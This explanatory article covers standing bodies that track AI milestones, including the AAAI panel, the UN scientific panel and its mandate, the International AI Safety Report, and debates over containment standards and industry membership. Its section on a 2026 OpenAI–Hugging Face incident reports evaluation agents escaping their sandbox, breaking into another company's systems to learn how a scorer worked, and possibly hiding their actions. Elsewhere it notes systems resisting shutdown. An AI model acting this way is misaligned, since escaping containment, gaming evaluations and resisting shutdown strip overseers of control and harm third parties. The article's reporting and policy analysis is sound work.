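# Standing Forums for Tracking AI Milestones and Advising Governments and Developers

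## What a standing forum is and where the idea came from

A standing forum on artificial intelligence (AI) is a permanent body in which people from universities, companies and governments follow the technology's progress, judge when it has reached an agreed milestone, and advise on how to respond. It keeps working between reports and events, and its membership changes over time. Climate science and ozone protection have had permanent scientific panels for decades. In AI, several organisations already do some of this work, and researchers have proposed designs for a body that would do more of it.

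### Tracking, judging and advising

A standing forum has three jobs. It tracks indicators, which are quantities followed over time, such as the computing power developers use to train a model. It judges whether AI has reached a milestone, and it advises named parties on what they should do.

These jobs need different evidence, though people often treat them as one. A tracker can simply publish a figure with its margin of error. A judge has to answer yes or no on whether a milestone has been reached. A false alarm makes the next announcement harder to believe, while a missed milestone leaves governments and companies working from outdated information. An adviser also needs a view about the burdens a recommendation would impose and who should bear them, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about those questions. A scientific assessment, which is a structured judgement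 by experts of what the existing evidence shows, therefore differs from a recommendation.

A milestone is a described event or level of ability that people can judge to have been reached or not. In 2016 the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* gave the example of a robot that can do all the ordinary cleaning of a house as well as a person can. To find out whether this robot exists yet, researchers might write a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a hundred household jobs each marked as done or not done. The share of jobs that the best robot completes, measured every six months, is then an indicator. If the researchers agree that completing 95 of the hundred jobs counts as success, 95 is the threshold. Passing the benchmark is not quite the same as reaching the milestone, because a robot could pass and still fail in a real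 house with stairs and a dog.

A threshold can also mark when an agreed action is due. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, describes AI developers' safety frameworks as typically if-then commitments, in which a developer specifies what it will do when its systems reach predefined thresholds.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category when more capable ones appear. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed limit for model size or the computing power used in training. Its definition includes specialised models and the agents and robots built on them. A forum that follows the frontier therefore has to keep revising the list of systems it watches.

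Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. Broadly, it means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more strictly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed people at most office work but failed at the rest would meet the broad definition but not the stricter one, so anyone who wants to announce that AGI has arrived must first choose a definition.

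### How a forum differs from its neighbours

Unlike a regulator, a standing forum cannot compel anyone to act. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can recall vehicles that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. A forum could tell the agency that a risk had grown, but it could not order a recall.

A testing laboratory examines models itself, while a standing forum would collect results from several laboratories, compare them, and explain what they show together. One such laboratory is Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed in February 2025. It evaluates models and publishes its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. The institute is not a regulator. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), it cannot compel a company to disclose information, require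 changes to a model before release, or block a release that it considers unsafe.

Standards bodies describe how to do things such as manage a risk or run a test. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission do this for AI, although *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) found that such early efforts had little implementation support, oversight or certification. A forum can take its measurement methods from a standard, but the standard will not contain that year's results.

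The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that represents AI developers. In June 2025 it published a technical report on risk categories and thresholds, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites. The report's subject is close to a standing forum's, but the Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies whose models the thresholds concern.

A one-off summit or meeting can put the right questions to the right people, but then it ends. On September 18, 2025, two non-profit organisations, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, brought policymakers and experts together in the US Capitol. They discussed which warning signs might indicate a transition to more general and autonomous systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Someone still has to watch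 for those signs after the meeting. The Global Future Council on AGI is harder to classify. It belongs to a network of more than 700 experts from universities, business, government and civil society. Its mix of people resembles that of a standing forum, but the World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* describes the whole network as "time-bound".

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI researchers made an early attempt at this kind of work in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI on society. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the study's panel, which had 25 members including them.

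Under its broad terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, the panel was to consider the nature and timing of potential AI successes, including the prospect that computers would match or surpass human abilities. It was also to respond to fears about the loss of human control and discuss what people might do in advance to improve the outcome. These tasks involved forecasts and advice, as defined above, but the terms did not cover how to recognise one of these successes when it came.

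After several months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel's members met at Asilomar in California on February 21 and 22, 2009. The chairs chose the place partly for its symbolism, since molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, limited the comparison. The biologists had suddenly gained the ability to modify genetic material and met during a moratorium on the research, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and some AI scientists found the pace disappointing.

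The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these fears suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. Other groups looked at nearer-term problems, including malicious software that could learn about its victims and legal liability for the decisions of autonomous machines. Although AAAI lists a focus group on the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, the chairs' report contains no dated forecasts or milestones that a later reader could check.

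Panelists presented highlights in July at IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference, and the chairs issued their interim report in August. They wrote that a final report had not yet appeared. Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished the text in a scholarly book, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

Opinion in the field changed quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides that looks back on the panel, Selman describes the general sentiment of 2009 as a call for careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, by his account, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. Machine perception had started to work, and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. Much of the change came from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which Selman says the field had not predicted. The shift shows how soon a careful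 survey of expert opinion can go out of date, though it does not prove that the panel was wrong about an intelligence explosion.

Horvitz (2014) wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that many of the panel's topics would not be easy to address in a single setting, so he persuaded Stanford University to host a permanent programme of that name. AAAI itself returned to the older format with a new presidential panel. Its report, AAAI (2025), came out sixteen years after the Asilomar meeting and includes chapters on AI evaluation and AGI.

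The White House report of 2016 also cited the panel, and came closer than the panel had to describing a tracking body. It recommended that a federal subcommittee on machine learning monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials on milestones, and update the list of milestones as knowledge advanced. It also asked companies to tell the government how likely they were to reach a milestone soon. The report said that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", a passage highlighted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). This is compatible with tracking milestones, because a government that sees no need to act yet still has good reason to ask for notice of when that changes.

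### The Commission on Frontier AI

By 2023 the discussion had become international. Ho and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, outlined four institutions that might help govern advanced AI. One of them, an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks. A separate organisation would set standards and monitor compliance.

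Their argument starts from the wide disagreement among experts about what advanced AI will do. Governments rarely act together on a problem they understand differently. Some dangers may call for international action before they materialise, but there is no widely accepted account of how AI is likely to develop to guide that action. A representative group of experts could provide one, or at least narrow the disagreement.

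Ho and colleagues used three environmental bodies as models. They took the aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive" from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Their idea for a founding "Conceptual Framework" came from IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. Such a framework gives researchers from different fields a common language so they can combine their work. The third body, the Scientific Assessment Panel, studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Ho and colleagues named it as a precedent but said little about what to copy from it.

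They acknowledged weaknesses in the plan. The IPCC's then most recent assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. The Commission might have to organise conferences and publish research agendas to create the literature it was supposed to assess. Including a broad spread of countries would make the body more legitimate, but it could also make scientific agreement harder, because AI has no mature discipline to insulate experts from the interests of the states that nominate them. They concluded that the objective was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a Commission might still fail to build consensus. They added that the speed of AI might call for "less institutionalized" advisory panels instead.

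The proposal covers assessment in detail and includes advice on managing risks, but it does not prescribe policy. It has no procedure for declaring that AI has reached a milestone. Of the three jobs, judging whether a milestone has been reached has the least basis in the environmental models.

### Permanence, for and against

Whether such a body should exist and whether it should be permanent are separate questions. Later sections test the arguments on both sides against the record of working institutions.

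One argument for permanence is that a single measurement cannot show a trend. The 2016 White House report made this point about surveys of experts, which it considered most useful when repeated often enough to detect changes in judgement. The AAAI panel took only one measurement, in 2009, whereas a body that met every year would have had a record of the shift that Selman described from memory. A permanent institution can also consult its own records. Horvitz wanted a public archive of reports and deliberations, and one of his questions for the Stanford study was how well people had predicted advances in AI in the past, which can be answered only if someone has kept the predictions.

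Another reason to make a forum permanent is that it will already be running when an emergency comes. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government, with support from 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned an international scientific report on advanced AI and gave it an initial mandate of one year. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argued that this work needed a permanent institutional home. They pointed out that any new process takes time to win support, negotiate its terms and hire staff. However, a lasting institution's mandate can still change. The AI Security Institute has no basis in legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in its mandate within 15 months.

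The IPCC's slowness, a common complaint about permanent bodies, comes largely from the way governments take part in its process. It has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, take on building consensus for AI. At that pace, a report on AI would describe systems that nobody used any more. Pouget and colleagues proposed an annual report on advanced AI, led by independent scientists within a permanent institution, alongside a slower and broader process at the United Nations.

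That answer could be criticised as duplication. By 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the national AI safety institutes and several groups of scientists were considering contributions of their own, alongside the British and UN efforts. Pouget and colleagues accepted some overlap because a single effort could not meet conflicting goals well. Wide participation slows the work, and relying strictly on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest company data. They suggested shared advisers and observer seats to keep the efforts in touch, but warned that too close a connection could slow or compromise the independent report.

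An official body can lend authority to weak evidence, and making the body permanent answers this objection less than any other. Much of the best information on frontier models is proprietary, and political pressure can soften the rest. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused even the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The AAAI panel is a small example from within AI. Its eminent members had little evidence about the long term, but one of their suggestions was to tell the public how comfortable scientists felt. A permanent panel could have revised that message as researchers' views changed, but it would also have had more authority with the public while the message was out of date.

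## The AI bodies that exist and what each may do

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its experts, who come from every region, assess the evidence and report to governments, which is much of what Ho and colleagues wanted a Commission on Frontier AI to do. However, the panel cannot test models and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Some national institutes can test models and private councils are free to give advice, so in 2026 several organisations share the functions of a standing forum.

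### The UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly set up the panel in a 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which provides for 40 members serving in a personal capacity for three years. Their main job is to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts by synthesising and analysing existing research. The Assembly asked for one summary report a year and allowed the panel to add thematic briefs. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who can update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

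The resolution requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", nearly the same formula that Ho and colleagues took from the IPCC. The panel can therefore write that a safeguard tends to fail under certain conditions, but it should not recommend that governments require a different one. A panel that chooses the subjects of its own briefs still has some influence over what governments discuss.

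The members also have to rely on other people's findings. The resolution gives them no right to examine a model or see a company's records, and it contains no procedure for setting a milestone or declaring that AI has reached one. Military uses of AI are outside the mandate. That exclusion is awkward for a body that follows frontier models, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to armed forces as well as to criminals and the people who defend against them.

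Each year the panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days that the same resolution established for governments and other interested parties. The Dialogue's co-chairs then write a summary, but no government has to respond to the panel's findings.

Governments could end or rewrite the panel's mandate before its first members finish their terms. Those terms run from February 12, 2026 to February 11, 2029, according to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

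### The American objections

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Six months later, it appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The Inquirer reported that Lovelace, a US official, gave two reasons. She said "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the Trump administration was concerned about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

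The first reason does not fit this panel well, since the resolution gives the panel no authority over anyone. It makes more sense as an objection to what the panel might become, or to the weight other governments might give its findings. The second reason is stronger. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review, but all three reviewing organisations belong to the UN system. The resolution also had him recommend exactly 40 names for the Assembly to appoint, so governments did not choose among competing candidates. None of this shows that the members are unqualified or that a government controls them.

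Other American officials rejected international authority over AI in broader terms. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, said on February 20, 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) also reports that the United States signed the summit's main statement, which 86 countries supported and which highlighted voluntary, non-binding initiatives. Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that in September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence". The United States has been willing to sign statements that impose no obligations, but it opposed the appointment of a panel that has no power to impose them, so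 a forum cannot count on American support just because it lacks powers.

### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. The report's stated purpose is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. It covers seven domains, from scientific advances and economic effects to human rights and child safety. The panel described it as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027.

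Some of the contents resemble what a tracking body would publish. According to Le Poidevin's news report, the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, and that systems might come to complete work that takes people days or weeks. It was unclear whether productivity gains would lead to broader economic growth. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quoted the panel as writing that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". AI agents are systems that act towards a goal with some independence. The panel also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

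The panel said that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This is a reason to publish uncertain findings early, which a permanent body can do more easily than a commission that reports once. How much evidence should be enough for action depends partly on the consequences of acting wrongly, so that question lies outside the panel's mandate.

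The resolution requires the annual report to be non-prescriptive, but it does not stop the co-chairs or the Secretary-General from drawing their own conclusions. Presenting the report, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, said that the risks were "too high" and that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. Guterres urged leaders to act together "without delay". People who first learn about the science through a press conference may mistake these views for the panel's findings.

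In November 2026 the panel published a brief on capacity-building, which means developing the skills, data, computing power and institutions that a country needs to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's findings that developing frontier models is only one possible route, and that systems built for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. The panel left countries to decide which approach suited them.

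The brief also warns that models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A test in English can therefore mislead people about how useful or safe the same model is in other languages. The panel pointed to test sets developed with native speakers as a way for countries to check for themselves.

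The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the next annual report should inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The panel's first thematic brief, published in September 2026, dealt with an emergency that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

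The companies involved were thus the first to investigate. OpenAI then engaged outside organisations: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, stressed that METR's review would be brief and answer a specific set of questions. METR had said explicitly that the review was not a comprehensive search for root causes. Meanwhile, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records.

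OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on August 26. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released an advance unedited version of its brief on September 21, ten weeks after the attack ended. World leaders were gathering in New York that week. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives the brief's main conclusions.

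The facts of the breach were public by then, and the panel contributed by connecting them with earlier research. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with Ressa, said researchers had long identified three conditions that could lead to this: the system must have a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers did not intend, it must be capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment must allow it to do so. He said all three had come together in July in a real system outside the laboratory.

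The panel offered two readings of the incident. Its default reading was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were improving more slowly than AI's capabilities. The more serious possibility was that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody chose, so that they break safety rules they understand and hide what they are doing. Better-built test environments would do much to solve the first problem but might not solve the second, because an agent that understands its safeguards could plan around them.

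The panel also separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would remain controllable. This caution is appropriate for a scientific assessment, though the press release uses stronger language, describing the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling".

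On policy, the brief reviewed practices such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. The panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security between countries as well as corporate governance. These passages barely stay within the non-prescriptive mandate, because a government reading about the success of incident reporting in aviation, two months after an AI company's agents attacked another company, can infer what the panel would have recommended.

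Although ten weeks is fast for an international scientific assessment, it is slow for a warning. The panel could not have warned anyone in July, because companies don't have to notify it of incidents and it has no investigators. It relied on facts that other organisations had established, and METR's outside review had a narrow scope. To judge such events itself, a standing forum would need earlier access to the evidence than the panel has.

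### The safety report, the institutes and the AGI council

The International AI Safety Report is the UN panel's closest counterpart. It continues work that the British government commissioned at Bletchley Park, and Bengio also chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The report concentrates on general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them, so it can go into more technical detail than a report that also has to cover agriculture and culture. Like the UN panel, it assesses the evidence without recommending particular policies.

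A yearly schedule proved too slow even for this narrower subject, so the team issued two interim "Key Updates" in October and November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered technical safeguards. The updates let the writers revise their findings between editions without repeating the whole assessment. The report has no founding resolution comparable to the UN panel's, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat, so its continuation depends heavily on Britain.

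National institutes run tests on models, which neither group of report writers can do. In November 2024 institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share methods and results. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, including one on AI agents, to find out how much differences in method affect the results.

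The network has no legal power to demand a model for testing. Its members rely on their own governments' arrangements with developers, which can change quickly. On October 11, 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept US laboratories from giving Britain's institute early access to their models, according to CNA, a news outlet in Singapore. The block had cut off a leading tester from many of the models it most needed to see. Diplomacy can therefore leave gaps in such an institute's reports, and a forum that relied on them would have to point out those gaps.

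The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on AGI has the fewest formal constraints on what it can recommend. Its members can give advice without negotiating it among states, but no government has asked the council to assess the evidence on its behalf. The council can introduce an idea to influential people, but it offers no continuous record of AI's progress because its network is temporary.

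| Body | Mandate | Members | Frequency | Power to recommend | Power to test models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Annual report, with briefs as needed | None: "non-prescriptive" | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Assess research on general-purpose AI and its risks | More than 100 expert contributors, plus advisers whom governments and international organisations nominate | Annual report, with interim updates | None: evidence only | None |
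| Network of AI institutes | Share and improve methods of measuring advanced AI | National institutes and government offices | Meetings and occasional joint tests | Technical guidance, not binding | Members can test, usually with developers' consent |
| Council on AGI | Discuss AGI and its consequences | Invited experts from several sectors | Work during a limited term | Free to advise, with no official standing | None |

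None of these bodies is responsible for declaring that AI has reached an agreed milestone. The institutes produce some of the measurements needed for such a declaration, and the two scientific groups interpret them.

### The case for several bodies

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, Pouget and colleagues in 2024 based their plan for two reports on a trade-off between speed and political acceptance. Governments are more likely to accept conclusions they helped shape, and they can more easily ignore a report that independent scientists wrote without them.

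The UN's process was to involve its member states deeply over a multi-year cycle, while a separate body oversaw the scientists' annual report. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for that report and found a weakness in each. The network of AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had a limited membership, and the International Science Council had weaker funding.

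They also warned that a purely technical, scientist-led process at the UN might weaken its treatment of risk to satisfy a wide membership and still lack the legitimacy that government participation brings. The General Assembly then chose something close to such a process. Governments appointed the panel, but unlike with parts of the climate reports, they do not approve its text, and its findings are not subject to UN review.

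Judging by the first year, the warning was half right. The panel did not water down its treatment of risk. Its first brief was about losing control of AI and appeared within weeks of the main investigations. But the United States, where OpenAI and several other leading developers are based, voted against the appointment of the panel's members, and the speed of the panel's scientific work did not win American acceptance. Closer involvement by governments might not have won it either, given how broadly American officials reject the whole enterprise.

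There are still two reports, but the division between them has changed. Both are now annual and led by scientists, and they differ mainly in breadth. Bengio heads one and co-chairs the other, which makes coordination easier, as Pouget and colleagues hoped shared advisers would. His dual role also makes agreement between the reports weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

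### The scientists' letter of October 2026

After the July incident, some governments and scientists wanted a body that could do more than assess. On September 22, during the General Assembly, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement proposing that UN members consider founding an international body to write standards and make it possible to verify that developers follow them. The body would also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as Karadeglija reported. This last task comes close to the missing job of judging milestones, since somebody would have to decide when a threshold had been crossed. The statement did not create the body or name the thresholds.

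On October 13, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body to set industry-wide containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks. Containment means keeping a model from reaching systems outside its test environment. Developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure, and the body would keep a registry that should eventually become public. The signatories, who included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, also wanted developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first and to accept independent oversight.

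They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. The previous month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it had no formal enforcement mechanism, CNA noted. In BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, University of Toronto professor David Lie said the letter's drafters were worried about models breaking containment during testing and had talked to people in both AI and security before writing it.

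The plan combines two kinds of institution. An incident registry would suit a standing forum, and it would have given the UN panel a better starting point in September than a set of separate investigations. Setting standards for a whole industry is closer to regulation, at least if somebody enforces them. A government might well support the registry but refuse the standards, which is a reason to keep the two proposals separate.

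Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, whose mandate is non-prescriptive, yet he signed a public letter asking for a particular institution three weeks after the panel published its findings on the same subject. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution does not forbid them to campaign. But a critic who already distrusts the panel could use the letter to argue that the panel's assessment was a step towards a policy its co-chair preferred.

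On the Friday before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with risks from rogue AI systems. She did not address how laboratories outside Europe would come under a common standard. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk from AI.

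LeCun's diagnosis is compatible with most of what the letter's signatories asked for, since engineers often respond to repeated failures by agreeing on standards and recording what went wrong. His argument has more force against the wider claim that these incidents show humanity losing control of the technology. The UN panel's default interpretation about neglected cybersecurity had allowed for both his view and a more alarming one.

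### The Bridgetown summit and Canada's board

Guterres discussed an international framework at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on November 23, 2026. The UN panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that the incidents with AI models had prompted the meeting (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). In September, 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches, up from about 50 a year earlier.

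*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Guterres used his speech to ask countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. At the close he announced a more cautious call, asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A government could meet that request with a single meeting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to try to hold countries to the one-year request.

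Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework would include:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support to help every country put these into practice

Common testing methods would matter most to a forum that tracks milestones, because results are hard to combine when each country's institute measures something slightly different. Guterres also wanted comparable assessments, common terminology and a way to share lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency. He did not want one model of regulation for every country.

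Gill described the framework as a structure within which countries could build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Many countries have little to start from. He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. A global incident registry would miss many incidents if most poorer countries had nobody to notice or report them.

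The summit produced no agreement that binds governments. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm financial commitments. Guterres had proposed a fund for AI capacity-building with initial pledges of about three billion US dollars, but the declaration named no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, whose companies develop most frontier models. Support grew elsewhere for a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models, apparently the joint statement of September. By November, 32 states and the European Commission backed it, according to Head Topics.

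Canada has been pressing for a separate body, a "technology stability board". Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Evan Solomon, his AI minister, described a larger role in September, saying the board would evaluate models before their release to check that they do what they should (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). That would require access to unreleased models, which powers to monitor and recommend do not provide, and the board would be a regulator if it could also block releases.

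Solomon raised the idea again on December 3, 2026, days after the Canadian government disclosed an apparent attack on its own systems. He said Canada wanted to set up the board "very quickly". When reporters asked whether it would definitely exist or was still theoretical, he did not answer directly and said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

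## Members, money and access to company information

A forum needs members who understand frontier models, and many of the people who know them best work for the companies that build them. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) described significant gaps between academic and industry researchers in access to data, computing power and analytical tools. They also wanted to slow the movement of professors and promising students into industry. A panel of only professors might misjudge what the newest systems can do. Company employees would know more, but they would be judging their employers' products.

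### Options for company experts

Four of the UN panel's forty experts hold their primary posts at large US technology firms, Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that governments argued about their own influence over the panel but widely agreed that it should be independent of big technology companies. He questions whether it can be independent, because critics have accused some of those firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

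The UN panel's founding resolution did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure, but governments intended its experts to settle their own working procedures. Members with company posts can therefore help decide how the panel treats such posts. At the IPCC and IPBES, by contrast, a plenary of member governments decides the rules of procedure, including the policy on conflicts of interest (private interests that could distort a member's judgement).

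A forum could exclude company employees. This would remove the most obvious cause for suspicion, but the forum would lose current knowledge of how companies train and test their models. Some industry influence would remain, because companies fund much AI research and some leading academics also hold company posts. Peter Stone, who co-wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting*, was both a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and an executive director at Sony AI America.

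One Oxford proposal caps the number of industry experts, which lets a forum draw on some of their knowledge without allowing them to outvote everyone else. But they can still have more influence than their votes give them. If only four of forty members have first-hand experience of a large training run, the other thirty-six will tend to defer to them on that subject. A cap on the total also wouldn't prevent one company from taking all the industry places.

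Disclosure lets a forum seat the experts it wants while telling readers about their interests. But it does little unless members with serious conflicts also stand aside, which committees call recusal. Countries have written this into the form for expert groups under the Convention on Biological Diversity, in which each expert promises to withdraw from the relevant discussions or decisions if a conflict comes to light.

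A forum can also hear company experts as witnesses and have its members write the conclusions without them. But companies would have some control over what their witnesses talked about, and a witness who never sees the draft cannot correct a technical mistake in it. The members would also need enough expertise to notice an evasive answer.

Company engineers are most useful when a forum is choosing what to track, because they know which measurements reflect real progress and which are easy to manipulate. But when a forum judges whether one company's model has reached a milestone, that company's employees would do better as witnesses than as decision-makers. The same is true of rivals' employees, at least if reaching the milestone brings restrictions, because rivals would gain from those restrictions.

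### The ozone panel's industry engineers

The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) relies on disclosure and has many members from industry. It studies what people use ozone-depleting chemicals for and what could replace them. According to a document from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, the treaty requires member countries to review their controls on these chemicals at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels before each review.

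TEAP's current rules date from November 2012 (InforMEA, *Decision XXIV/8*, 2012), and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* gives the full text. The panel has about 18 to 22 members. Below it are committees of about 20 members each, which cover areas such as foams and fire suppression. Governments nominate the panel's members and the committees' co-chairs, and the parties appoint the panel for terms of up to four years. The co-chairs choose the other committee members, whose nominations require full consultation with their governments, so a company cannot place people on a committee by itself. Members serve as individual experts and may not take instructions from an employer or a government.

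Every year, members declare their own interests and those of their partners and dependants, including jobs, shares, patents and research grants. They also state who pays for their participation. They must report any material change within 30 days. A member may withhold commercially confidential information, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

Under the rules, neither a strong opinion nor a past job that could no longer affect a member's judgement counts as a conflict of interest. If consultation fails to resolve a dispute, three-quarters of the other members can vote to exclude the member concerned from a defined area of work. The excluded member may still answer colleagues' questions about it. The three-quarters threshold is high, and colleagues in similar jobs may be reluctant to start such a vote.

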